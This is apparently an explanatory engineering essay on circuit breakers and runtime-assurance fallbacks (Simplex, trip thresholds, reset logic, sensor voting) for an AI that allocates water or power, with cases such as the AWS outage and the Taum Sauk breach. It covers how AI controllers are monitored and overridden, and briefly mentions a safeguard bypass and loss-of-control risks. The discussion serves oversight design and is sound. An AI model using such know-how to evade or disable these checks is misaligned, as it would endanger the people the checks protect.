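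| Trip rule | Average hours to trip, demand 150 m³/h above forecast | Average hours to trip, demand 50 m³/h above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3.09 | 2.2 | 55 |
| Two in a row above 1.85 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Two of the last three above 2.00 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Cumulative sum, $k = 1.5$, $h = 1.71$ | 1.8 | 27 |
| Cumulative sum, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5.07$ | 2.6 | 10.5 |

The choice of rule matters a great deal for the small excess but hardly at all for the large one, which trips every rule within about three hours. If the AI never corrects its forecast, an excess of 50 cubic metres an hour removes about 2,700 of the tank's 3,000 cubic metres in 55 hours. A simple trigger that trips when the tank's volume falls to 1,000 cubic metres would act after 40 hours. The cumulative sum with $k = 0.5$ trips when the tank has lost about 525 cubic metres.

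Published figures for factory monitoring show the same pattern. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a single limit at three standard deviations with a cumulative sum that uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, both set to detect shifts in either direction. On average, the single limit gives a false alarm every 370 readings and takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The cumulative sum does better on both measures, with a false alarm every 465 readings and detection after 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single limit is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6. Operators often run the two together for this reason, according to the chapter, but a breaker that did so would also have the false trips of both.

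A lower $h$ speeds up detection but makes false trips more frequent. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* documents software that calculates the average time to detection and the average time between false alarms for any settings. In one of the published results it lists, a one-sided sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 3$ takes an average of 3.75 readings to detect a shift of 1.5 but gives a false alarm about every 118 readings. After a restart, when the original fault may still be there, the sum can start at $h/2$ instead of zero. In the chapter's example, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35 and shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 readings to 430.

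All of these figures assume that the readings are independent, but forecast errors usually aren't. If the AI underestimates demand at 2 p.m. on a hot day, it will probably underestimate it at 3 p.m. as well. In an example from Bourazas, successive readings had a correlation of 0.5, and a cumulative sum designed for one false alarm in 200 readings produced one in 38. With hourly readings, that means a false alarm about every day and a half instead of every eight days. The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and add up only the prediction errors, which restores the intended rate if the prediction model is good. Correlation also makes persistence delays less effective, and a stuck sensor defeats them entirely because it keeps repeating the same false reading.

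### How little a clean record proves

The cost rule needs a value for $p$, and a utility that has been lucky may have no dangerous hours on record. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability that it never happens is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

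because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. After one year of hourly readings with no danger, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is $3/8760$, or about 0.00034, which would put the utility's threshold at 2.86. But the clean record sets no lower bound. If the true value is ten times smaller, the best threshold is 3.62, and a year without incident cannot tell the utility which of the two to use.

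Dangerous hours come in clusters, so they are not independent trials, and a whole summer is closer to being one trial. Ten summers without an emergency leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the yearly chance of an emergency (the $3/n$ shortcut gives 30%, as it is a little rough for small $n$). That is compatible with an emergency every four years. If each emergency lasted 50 hours, there could be 13 dangerous hours a year on average. Treating the same ten years as 87,600 independent hourly trials would give a bound of 0.3 hours a year, over 40 times lower.

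With only a few dangerous hours on record, a utility can choose nearly the right threshold without knowing how well its breaker works. Suppose it has four such hours, and their readings average 3. Even if the readings were independent, the 95% range for the true mean would run from about 2 to 4. The calculated threshold would change little across that range, from 2.50 for a mean of 2 to 2.75 for a mean of 4, but the share of dangerous hours that the breaker misses would fall from 69% to 11%.

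The utility could generate additional dangerous hours in a simulator, and probably should, but these will only be of the kinds the simulator's designers thought of. The utility would also still need another source for $p$.

Other thresholds lie beyond anything in the records. For example, the utility might want the breaker to reject any demand reading too high to be believable, and define that as a level that real demand would exceed only once in a century. With 20 years of data, it has to extrapolate. The usual tool is extreme-value theory, which fits a curve to the largest value in each year. The level that the yearly maximum exceeds once in $T$ years on average is

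$$z_T = \mu + \beta\,\frac{e^{\xi y} - 1}{\xi}, \qquad y = -\ln\!\left(-\ln\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets the location of the curve, $\beta$ its spread and $\xi$ its shape. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $\mu + \beta y$. A positive $\xi$ means that much larger extremes are possible, and a negative one means that demand has a ceiling.

With $\mu = 600$ and $\beta = 50$ cubic metres an hour, the level exceeded every second year is between 618 and 619 whether $\xi$ is −0.2, 0 or 0.2. For the same three values of $\xi$, the ten-year level is 691, 713 or 742, and the hundred-year level is 750, 830 or 977. Twenty years of data contain about ten maxima above the two-year level but only about two above the ten-year level, where the curves have only begun to separate, so it is often impossible to tell from such a record which shape is right.

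Even if the utility knew that $\xi$ was zero, estimating $\mu$ and $\beta$ from 20 maxima would leave a 95% band of roughly 740 to 920 around the hundred-year level. If the utility sets its limit at 750, the breaker may reject a correct reading on the hottest day of the century. With a limit of 977, it would accept a reading of 900 from a faulty meter. These bands also assume that the next hundred years will resemble the past 20, and that assumption may be wrong.

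### Working back from a physical limit

Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork when they know the point at which equipment fails. They set the trip point back from that limit by enough to cover instrument error and response time. They don't have to estimate $p$ or $C_M$, because the aim is to trip before the limit every time, within a stated confidence.

Nuclear plants have the most thoroughly documented method for calculating a trip threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires that automatic protection correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. Arnholt (2011), in *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report*, works through an example for the mPower, a reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. The reactor's safety analysis sets an *analytical limit*, the value by which protection must have acted. This limit is short of the safety limit to allow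 for response time and for errors in the analysis. In the example, the analytical limit is a pressure of 1,047.0 pounds per square inch.

The pressure channel has seven sources of error. The largest are the effect of the surroundings on the sensor (27.5 pounds per square inch), drift between calibrations (13.75) and calibration tolerance (5.5). Independent random errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction, so Arnholt squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

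$$\sqrt{27.5^2 + 13.75^2 + 5.5^2 + 2.75^2 + 1.1^2 + 0.69^2 + 0.55^2} \approx 31.4$$

Simply adding the seven would give 51.8. He then subtracts a further margin of 55, for rounding and to avoid needless trips in the example, and arrives at a trip point of

$$1047.0 - 31.4 - 55.0 = 960.6$$

The margin is larger than the calculated error, and no formula determines it. Arnholt describes it as discretionary, a matter of engineering judgment. A larger margin moves the trip point closer to normal operation, where ordinary fluctuations can cause a trip, so the method also requires some room between the two. When the trip point is already very close to the normal operating value, the margin may be reduced to zero.

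The square-root method works only for independent random errors. Arnholt adds related errors together before combining them with the rest, and counts a *bias*, an error that always goes in the same direction, at its full size. The wrong scaling factor at Lake Lanier was a bias. If the Corps had known about it, they could have allowed for it or corrected it. Because they did not know, only a large enough discretionary margin could have helped.

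The allowance for sensor drift depends on whether successive drifts are assumed to be independent. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) mentions a sensor whose manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. If the sensor drifts steadily in one direction, the allowance should be four times 0.25%, or 1%. If each six-month drift is random and independent, the square-root method gives 0.5%. Engineers and NRC staff have debated which to use. The choice matters in practice, since the guide reports that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions have caused operational problems.

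The NRC-endorsed standard calls for each random error estimate to cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the errors, this takes at least 59 measurements, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This is the rule of three again. An engineer can test a pressure sensor that many times in a week, but a utility would have to wait for 59 heatwaves. When even a sensor has too little data, the standard calls for a bounding value with a written justification.

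The same calculation for the utility's tank has to allow for a falling level:

$$V_{\text{trip}} = V_{\text{limit}} + r\,T + e + m$$

Here $V_{\text{limit}}$ is the volume at which the hospital loses pressure, $r$ is the rate at which the tank drains, $T$ is the time from crossing the line until the fallback has stopped the fall, $e$ is the gauge error and $m$ is the discretionary margin. Suppose the hospital needs 400 cubic metres in the tank, which drains at 250 an hour. Up to an hour can pass before the next reading, and the timetable's pumps need another hour to catch up, so $T$ is two hours. The gauge may be wrong by 2% of the tank's capacity, or 60 cubic metres, and the utility adds a margin of 40:

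$$V_{\text{trip}} = 400 + 250 \times 2 + 60 + 40 = 1000$$

Half of that figure covers the response time, so a better gauge would help the utility very little. Reading the level every ten minutes would lower the trip point by about 208 cubic metres. The calculation is most vulnerable to an error in $r$, the assumed drain rate. When the gauge error is at its largest, the margin of 40 protects the hospital only up to a drain rate of 270 cubic metres an hour. At 500 an hour, the tank would be empty before the pumps caught up, even if the breaker tripped at the correct level.

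If the utility calculated with 500 from the start, the trip point would be 1,500, half the tank. The AI saves money by letting the level fall while electricity is expensive and refilling when it is cheap. If it regularly runs the tank down to 1,200, a breaker set at 1,500 would trip on ordinary days. The utility would then have to choose between a faster fallback, a larger tank and an AI with less freedom to save money.

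## What happens after a trip, and how normal operation resumes

Demand for water and power continues after a breaker trips, so a breaker that only stops the allocator may replace one danger with another. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that a car can brake and stay where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its safe state may be a circle that it can fly while somebody deals with the problem. An allocator is more like the aircraft, since switching off a water utility's pumps would not put the utility in a safe state. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but the law rarely specifies what counts as one, as *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out.

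### Five responses to the same morning

Suppose the hypothetical utility's breaker trips at 6 a.m. Overnight, the AI sent 1,000 cubic metres an hour into the tank, which matched demand. Demand now rises to 1,600 and stays there. If the breaker freezes the last allocation, a full tank lasts

$$\frac{3000}{1600 - 1000} = 5 \text{ hours}$$

The hospital loses pressure sooner, after 4 hours and 20 minutes, because it needs 400 cubic metres in the tank.

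The breaker could instead limit how much the AI can change the inflow each hour, hand control to a simple rule, cut off some users, or call an operator. The table compares these responses for a case in which the pumps can deliver up to 1,800 cubic metres an hour but need an hour to reach full output, and the farms draw 500 of the 1,600.

| Response at 6 a.m. | Tank full (3,000 m³) | Tank half full (1,500 m³) |
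|---|---|---|
| Freeze the inflow at 1,000 | Hospital loses pressure after 4 h 20 min | After 1 h 50 min |
| Let the AI raise the inflow by at most 100 each hour | Level falls to 1,500 and holds | Hospital loses pressure after 2 h 40 min |
| Hand over to a rule that runs all the pumps | Level falls to 2,400, then recovers | Level falls to 900, then recovers |
| Freeze the inflow and cut off the farms | Hospital loses pressure after 26 h | After 11 h |
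| Call an operator, who starts all the pumps two hours later | Level falls to 1,200, then recovers | Hospital loses pressure after 1 h 50 min |

A freeze is safe for as long as storage can cover the difference between the frozen allocation and actual demand. It would suit a ten-minute computer restart at 2 a.m. A freeze can also overfill a tank. If the breaker froze the inflow at 1,600 in the evening and demand then fell to 1,000, a half-full tank would overflow after two and a half hours. Power grids store so little energy that frozen instructions would soon be wrong, and other generators or batteries would have to make up the difference automatically. The breaker must freeze the last order that passed its checks, rather than the order that tripped it, such as one to stop the pumps.

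Limiting the size of changes leaves the AI in charge, so it works best when the AI is roughly right. With a limit of 100 cubic metres an hour, the hourly deficits in the example are 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100, totalling 1,500. Halving the limit to 50 would raise the total to 3,300 and empty even a full tank, so a tight limit can be more dangerous than a loose one. When the AI is wrong, the limit only delays the harm. If the AI stopped all inflow at night, a half-full tank would be empty in an hour and a half. With a limit of 100, the AI would take five hours to empty it, and somebody could intervene in that time.

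### Switching while the fallback can still recover

The simple rule protects the hospital in both columns of the table. Simplex is an established design for this kind of handover. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a process-control architecture dating from 20 years earlier. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but has not been proved safe, a simple controller that has been verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. The complex controller can be a neural network. Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism checks a controller's instructions during operation and overrides unsafe ones.

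In each control period, the design works as follows.

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where that action would leave the system at the end of the period, with an allowance for prediction error.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could keep the system safe from there. The states from which it could do so form the *recoverable region*.
4. If the predicted state is inside the region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over at once.
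5. The simple controller stays in charge until the system meets a separate condition for handing back.

The switch has to happen at the edge of the recoverable region, as *Certified Control* (2021) explains in connection with self-driving vehicles. Waiting until the system reaches an unsafe state would be too late. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. If the brakes slow a car by $a$ and the wall is at distance $s$, the highest speed from which it can stop is

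$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2as}$$

Hard braking of 8 metres per second squared can stop a vehicle within two feet from about 7 miles per hour. From 100 miles per hour, the brakes must go on about 125 metres from the wall.

The utility can calculate its own recoverable region. Its old timetable would be a poor fallback here because it ignores the tank level, but a rule that runs all the pumps whenever the tank is below 2,000 cubic metres is nearly as simple. Assume that demand never exceeds 1,600 cubic metres an hour, and let $q$ be the inflow that the AI proposes for the next hour. The tank may lose $1600 - q$ during that hour. If the breaker then switches, it may lose as much again while the pumps build up to full output. The order is therefore safe only if the current volume satisfies

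$$V \geq 400 + 2\,(1600 - q)$$

The breaker accepts an order of 1,300 only if the tank holds at least 1,000 cubic metres, and an order of 1,000 only if it holds at least 1,600. An order of zero would require 3,600, which is more than the tank can hold, so the breaker would always reject it. A real utility would add allowances for gauge error and a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes subtracting the furthest that the system can move in one time step as a common technique.

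This rule can be too cautious. If demand in the middle of the night never exceeds 1,100, an order of 700 is safe with 1,200 cubic metres in the tank, but the formula above would require 2,200. The guarantee also depends on the assumed maximum. If a heatwave pushed demand to 1,900, even all the pumps running could not keep up, and the recoverable region would shrink every hour until it disappeared. Perez describes a similar limit on railways, where no regulation can shorten the distance a train needs to stop, but a speed limit can keep that distance acceptable. The utility's equivalent is to make the AI keep more water in the tank.

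*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of Simplex with a learned controller on a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning regulated the voltage from the solar panels. The fallback was a droop controller, a simple and long-established type that responds in proportion to changes in load.

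They first found a *barrier certificate* for the droop controller. This is a function $h$ of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $h$ is positive, the droop controller can keep the grid safe indefinitely. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts the value of $h$ one step ahead, written $\hat{h}$, and subtracts $\lambda$, the largest error that the prediction could contain. It switches to the droop controller if

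$$\hat{h} - \lambda \leq 0$$

or if some measurement could leave its permitted range within the step.

To find out whether this rule switched too early, they replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, just under the limit of 0.4944. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit about three time steps (nine milliseconds) later. That was enough time for a droop controller inside the simulator. The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 milliseconds. A fallback with the same delay would have used up about half of the nine milliseconds.

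The fallback, a droop controller, was slower than the neural network. With only the solar panels connected to the main grid, it took an average of 102.3 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 67.5 for the neural network. The proof applies only to a mathematical model of the microgrid, not to the equipment itself. The model's voltages differed from the simulator's by an average of at most 0.12%, but the study did not compare them with a real grid's.

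Because the safety argument depends on the fallback and the decision module, engineers don't have to repeat it whenever they change the complex controller, which helps a utility that retrains its AI every few months. But the recoverable region is hard to compute for a large network. Engineers can calculate a conservative region in advance, which will make the breaker trip more often than necessary, or simulate the fallback during operation, which becomes less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one case study, simulated F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. At the utility, the breaker could keep a pumping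 plan that had already passed its checks and replace it only when a newer one passed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is still limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable region.

### Cutting use in stages

If supply can't rise, demand has to fall. Cutting off the farms stretches the hospital's water from 4 hours and 20 minutes to 26 hours in the first column of the table. The utility can do this safely if it has separate valves for the farms and the crops can wait. (Who should be cut first is partly a political question.)

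Load-shedding relays on power grids, which use no machine learning, work in stages that each disconnect a set share of demand at a set frequency. For example, a scheme on a 50-hertz grid might have stages at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6 and 48.4 hertz that each disconnect 10% of demand, with switches that take a quarter of a second to open. If power stations supplying 15% of demand fail, the frequency might start to fall by half a hertz per second. The first stage reduces the shortfall to 5%, so the frequency falls only a third as fast. It still reaches 48.8 hertz, where the second stage turns the shortfall into a 5% surplus and the frequency recovers. The scheme has then disconnected 20% of demand to cover a 15% shortfall.

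Smaller stages would reduce the excess. With stages of 5% every tenth of a hertz, the scheme would stop after three and disconnect exactly 15% of demand. A grid with less spinning machinery has less momentum, so its frequency might fall three times as fast. The original scheme would then trigger its third stage before the second had taken effect, and it would disconnect 30% of demand. These figures ignore the help that the remaining generators would normally provide.

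Staged shedding works only if the relays are fast enough and can disconnect at least as much demand as the grid has lost in supply. Even then it can't fix every kind of fault, and it did not prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

### Handing over to a person

An operator can consider things that no sensor measures, such as a hospital's call about a dialysis patient. Sharma and Pursiainen expect people to be better than AI at interpreting unfamiliar situations and making moral judgements, but note that stress and too much information make human judgement worse in a crisis.

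Time is the easiest condition to check. In the example, the operator has to start the pumps within 3 hours and 20 minutes if the tank is full and within 50 minutes if it is half full. Some emergencies leave almost no time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness during a steep turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was telling him by radio for the third time to recover when an automatic system took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A breaker that calls an operator should likewise have an automatic fallback in case nobody answers.

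Operators also need practice, but they get very little when the allocator works well. If the breaker trips once in three years and eight operators share the shifts, each will run the system by hand in a real emergency about once in 24 years. The breaker with 55 false trips a year would give each of them about seven chances a year to practise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the loss of human competence among the ways organisations could gradually lose control of AI systems. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no measurements of how quickly skills fade, and neither does the one by Sharma and Pursiainen, which recommends substantial investment in simulation and exercises. A utility could also schedule regular shifts under manual control and accept slightly higher electricity bills.

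### When the breaker itself is compromised

Gruetzemacher proposes that AI systems in general should default to disconnection rather than continued operation if their circuit breakers are compromised. Disconnection mostly causes inconvenience when the system is a chatbot, but when it allocates water or power, the consequences depend on what gets disconnected.

Disconnecting the AI from the pumps is reasonably safe if a working fallback takes over. The breaker can send a regular signal, known as a heartbeat, to a relay that connects the AI to the pumps. When the signal stops, the relay connects the fallback instead. Disconnecting the pumps or the users instead would cause the shortage that the breaker was supposed to prevent. It would also help attackers, since anyone who could damage the breaker could cut off the town's water without gaining control of the AI.

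Gruetzemacher acknowledges this kind of harm, warning that losing power could affect life-support equipment, but doesn't estimate it. Because a false trip would be so serious, the paper considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a wide scale. Perez adds that abruptly stopping a process plant, such as a chemical works, can cause the release the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

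The F-16's automatic recovery system has the opposite default. If a subsystem it depends on has failed, the recovery system must not activate, and the pilot keeps control. Its designers had to consider, for example, that faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The right default for the utility depends on why the breaker stopped working. With one dangerous hour in a thousand and a missed trip 50 times as costly as a false one, leaving the AI unprotected during a day of repairs costs on average

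$$24 \times 0.001 \times 50 = 1.2$$

or slightly more than one false trip. For an ordinary fault, there is little to choose between leaving the AI in charge and switching to the fallback. If somebody has tampered with the breaker, one in a thousand is no longer a credible estimate, because the intruder probably plans to misuse the allocator next. Gruetzemacher's default is then correct, as long as it disconnects the AI and leaves the water running.

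### Deciding when to reset

Rules for stopping AI systems give little guidance on restarting them. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the condition that caused the trip has cleared. A *latched* one keeps the fallback running until the system meets a separate release condition, which may include a person's approval. Automatic reset suits causes that clear up by themselves and that the breaker can measure, such as a sensor that dropped out for a minute. Some power-line breakers reconnect automatically because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, are brief, but they stay open if the fault persists after a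 few attempts.

Manual reset is safer when nobody knows why the breaker tripped. Gruetzemacher warns that removing a restriction before dealing with its cause restores the original danger. Perez describes a case in which a reset did wait for evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models after a US government directive that cited a way around their safeguards. It restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the method. But with manual reset, the utility may run on an inferior fallback all night if the only authorised engineer is asleep.

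Programmers use a compromise between the two. Their circuit breakers, which involve no machine learning, have three states named after the electrical kind:

- *Closed* is normal operation. Requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- *Open* follows a trip. The breaker rejects every request immediately, which gives the failing service time to recover.
- *Half-open* begins when a timer runs out. The breaker lets a few trial requests through, closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

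A failed trial of an allocator could leave a district without water, which is worse than the error message a user may see after a failed trial request. The utility should therefore begin the half-open state without giving the AI any control. The AI can calculate its orders while the fallback runs the pumps, and engineers can compare those orders with the fallback's. Damare and colleagues describe a similar *shadow mode* for retraining their neural network, in which a simulation estimates what the network's proposed actions would have done. Next, the AI could control one pump, or all of them within tight limits. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests that systems return in a diagnostic "safe mode".

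A short run without failures is weak evidence, and a successful trial can be especially misleading if conditions are easy. If the AI failed on a hot afternoon, ten cool nights would provide very little relevant evidence. Engineers should also replay the data from the hours before the trip and check what the AI orders now.

### Preventing rapid cycling

If the breaker trips and resets at the same value, it can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the AI has a persistent fault and drains the tank by 250 cubic metres an hour, while the fallback refills it at the same rate. With hourly readings and a single level of 1,000 cubic metres, the breaker trips, resets an hour later at 1,250 and trips again an hour after that, which adds up to 12 trips a day. If it resets only at 2,000, refilling takes four hours and draining another four, so it trips three times a day. Using separate levels, which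 engineers call *hysteresis*, reduces wear on the pumps and gives staff time to notice the pattern. It doesn't repair the AI, so the utility should also require a manual reset after, say, the second trip in a day.

Damare and colleagues let the reset level depend on how fast conditions are changing. Their system hands control back to the neural network only if

$$h \geq m\,\eta\,|\dot{h}|$$

where $\eta$ is the length of a time step and $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ is changing. At that rate, $h$ would need at least $m$ steps to fall to zero. If the utility requires six hours and the tank level is changing by 250 an hour, the reset level is 1,500 above the trip level, or 2,500. This doesn't strictly guarantee six quiet hours, because the AI may drain the tank faster after the handover. Using the fastest possible rate would guarantee it, but the fallback might then stay in charge for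 longer than necessary.

### An outage that automatic recovery prolonged

In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lasted more than 14 hours, although the fault that caused it lasted less than three, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The systems involved were conventional software. Late on October 19, a defect in an automated system deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services in the region depended on. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

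Another system tracked the physical servers that AWS rents out. It held a temporary lease on each server and needed the database to renew it regularly. During the fault, many leases expired. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. It put the renewals back in the queue, and AWS says the system entered "congestive collapse".

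As a simplified example, suppose a system can renew 100 expired leases a minute, works on all of them at once, and abandons any that take longer than five minutes. It can renew 500 in time. If 5,000 expire together, each takes 50 minutes, so the system keeps abandoning and retrying them all without renewing any.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. After several failed attempts, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

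By then a backlog of network settings had built up, and new servers were starting before their settings arrived. Automatic health checks on these servers alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing equipment from service and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the failover. All the healthy equipment returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

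Each automatic response was reasonable for a small fault. A system should normally retry a failed renewal and take a server out of service when it fails its health check. AWS announced that it would limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove during a failover. It also said it would restrict incoming work based on queue length. A utility with a breaker in each of 20 districts could similarly limit how much capacity its breakers can remove, so that a shared fault couldn't close every valve at once.

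### Demand surges on reconnection

Water and power users also build up a backlog of demand during an outage. Electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, so 1,000 heaters of 2 kilowatts each, running a quarter of the time, draw about 500 kilowatts together. After a long winter outage, every room is cold and all the heaters switch on at once, drawing 2,000 kilowatts. Grid engineers call this *cold load pickup*. If they reconnect a whole district expecting its usual demand, the surge may trip the breaker again.

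Suppose the utility's breaker cuts off the farms for six hours, which postpones 3,000 cubic metres of irrigation. The tank is full again when the farms are reconnected, and they take the postponed water over three hours on top of normal demand. Total demand is then 2,600 cubic metres an hour, but the pumps can supply only 1,800, so the tank falls to 600 cubic metres. A breaker with a trip level of 1,000 cubic metres would trip again, although the AI had done nothing wrong.

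The utility can avoid this by reconnecting the farms in groups and limiting how much extra water they may take. If the farms spread the 3,000 cubic metres over 15 hours, total demand is 1,800 cubic metres an hour, which the pumps can just supply. AWS recovered in much the same way. Its engineers began relaxing their limits on new requests at 11:23 a.m., after the number of requests had stabilised, and removed the last of them almost two and a half hours later.

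## Breakers that fail to trip, trip needlessly or are switched off

The calculations so far have assumed that the breaker works when the utility needs it, but its sensor can stick, its program can crash and its relay can jam. A breaker that has failed looks just like one that has had no reason to trip, so staff may discover the fault only in an emergency. The figures and cases below come from industrial plants and a stockbroker, and none of the systems used machine learning.

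### How likely the breaker is to have failed already

Engineers call one complete chain from sensor to relay a *channel*. Suppose that faults which would prevent a trip occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ and stay hidden until the next *proof test*, in which staff check that the breaker really does trip. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that the channel has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next, where $T$ is the interval between tests. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the average:

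$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With two such faults per million hours and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the breaker's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.0088, meaning it would fail in about one emergency in 114.

The utility could add a second channel and let either one trip the breaker. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed would average $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.0001. In practice, one event can disable both, such as a flooded cabinet or the same calibration mistake. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and write $\beta$ for the share of faults that arise this way. The notes then give

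$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2} + \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda T\right)^2}{3}$$

With $\beta$ at 10%, shared causes contribute 0.00088 and independent faults 0.00008. The total is about 0.001, roughly nine times better than one channel rather than 86 times. A third identical channel would hardly help, because it would leave the 0.00088 unchanged.

The value of $\beta$ therefore matters more than the number of channels, and it is hard to estimate. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, written as part of a project for the petroleum industry, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) base their values on operating experience. A new breaker for an AI allocator has no operating record. If both channels ran the same program on the same data, a software fault would disable both, and $\beta$ for such faults would be close to 100%. The utility would do better to pair a float switch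 with a pressure gauge.

More frequent tests also help. One channel tested monthly has a PFD of 0.0007, slightly better than two channels tested yearly. If the utility has two channels, it can test them six months apart. A common-cause failure then lasts at most six months, which halves its contribution to the PFD, provided that staff who find that one channel has failed check the other immediately.

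### How many sensors must agree

A utility that uses several channels has to choose a voting rule, which sets how many channels must signal a trip before the breaker acts. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, calculates false-trip rates by applying the same rule to faulty signals. If either of two channels can trip the breaker on its own, a faulty signal from either can cause a false trip.

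The table uses the failure rate and $\beta$ from above. It also assumes that each channel sends a false trip signal ten times per million hours and that repairs take a day.

| Channels that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | False trips from faulty channels |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 0.009 | One in 11 years |
| One of two | 0.001 | One in 6 years |
| Two of two | 0.017 | One in 114 years |
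| Two of three | 0.001 to 0.002 | One in 113 years |

Two-of-two voting nearly eliminates false trips, but one dead channel blocks a genuine trip. Two-of-three voting limits both problems because it tolerates one channel that is dead or stuck on "trip". The last row gives a range because there are two ways to treat shared causes of failure. The basic formula assumes that a shared cause always disables all three channels. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting, where any two failed channels block a trip.

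For the hypothetical utility, the choice of voting scheme could depend on what the breaker does when it trips. One-of-two voting would suit a breaker that hands the pumps to the old timetable, because this does little harm. Two-of-three voting would be better for a breaker that cuts off a district, because that does real harm if nothing is wrong.

Voting among three meters would not remove the 55 false trips a year that the utility's cost-based threshold produces. Those trips happen on days when demand is high but the tank could have met it, and three working meters would all show the same high demand.

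### The Taum Sauk reservoir

On December 14, 2005, pumps at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri overfilled its mountaintop reservoir. Water ran over the wall and the dam gave way. The station generated electricity by letting water flow back down from the reservoir, which had no spillway and depended on instruments to stop the pumps in time. The US energy regulator appointed three engineers to investigate, and their report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), explains how both the main instruments and the backup failed.

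In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, had lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and replaced its level instruments. Bolting down the pipes that held the three pressure sensors would have pierced the liner, so the company attached the pipes to cables secured only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upward. A pressure sensor measures the depth of water above it, so one that rises by a foot gives a reading a foot too low.

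On September 27, 2005, staff found the water within four inches of the top of the wall, although the instruments showed it at its normal maximum level. One sensor was reading a foot higher than the other two. Staff removed it from the average, though it may have been the most accurate of the three, and added 0.4 feet to the remaining readings. By October 7 they had noticed that the pipes were out of place, and the company lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet.

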